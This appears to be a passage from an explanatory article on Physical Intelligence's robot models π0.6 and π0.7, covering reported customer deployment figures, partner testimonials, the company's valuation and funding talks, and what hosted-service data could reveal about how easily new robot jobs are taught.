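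The few published figures from customers' sites are for π0.6, the model before π0.7. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry robot from Weave Robotics that ran without help 92% of the time at Sea Breeze Cleaners. Another partner's robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse.

If 92% refers to working time, someone had to help the laundry robot for about 38 minutes in an eight-hour shift. One person could perhaps look after several of these robots, as long as they didn't all need help at once. That could be a good business well before robots reach 99.99%, at least for jobs where a mistake does little damage.

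In a February 2026 post by Physical Intelligence, a partner that packs online orders says its robots became noticeably smarter, faster and more reliable with each model from π0 to π0.6. The partner says this kind of packing had been impossible to automate because the items, packaging and procedures vary so much. The improvement suggests that progress on the general model also helps with specific jobs. But the partner's own experience and data probably grew over the same period, and Physical Intelligence chose which customers to feature.

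### Investors and revenue

Investors have become much more optimistic about the company since π0.7's release. In April 2026, its most recent valuation was $5.6 billion, according to BusinessGhana. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports that it later raised money at $11.5 billion and by late October was in talks at about $20 billion. The new round would bring in at least $1 billion, and existing investors Avenir and Lux Capital were in talks to lead it. As of early December, neither the round's closing nor a model newer than π0.7 appears to have been announced.

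Bloomberg's sources said Physical Intelligence had no revenue yet, though the hosted service had increased investors' interest. The valuation therefore depends on what investors expect the models to be able to do. Skild AI, which also develops general software for robots and was valued at $14 billion in January, said in September that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million. Some customers are evidently willing to pay for this kind of software, but Skild's revenue doesn't show whether they are paying for robots that can do new jobs or for robots that do one job well.

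Levine wouldn't predict when a system based on π0.7 would be ready for everyday use. He said progress had been faster than he expected a couple of years ago.

The hosted service could provide better evidence than the valuation. Physical Intelligence will be able to see how many hours of recordings each customer uploads before its robot is good enough to put to work. If that number falls sharply from one model to the next, including for jobs unlike anything in the training data, then broader training is making new jobs easier to teach. Recombination is saving much less work than the counting suggests if every new customer still needs weeks of recordings.
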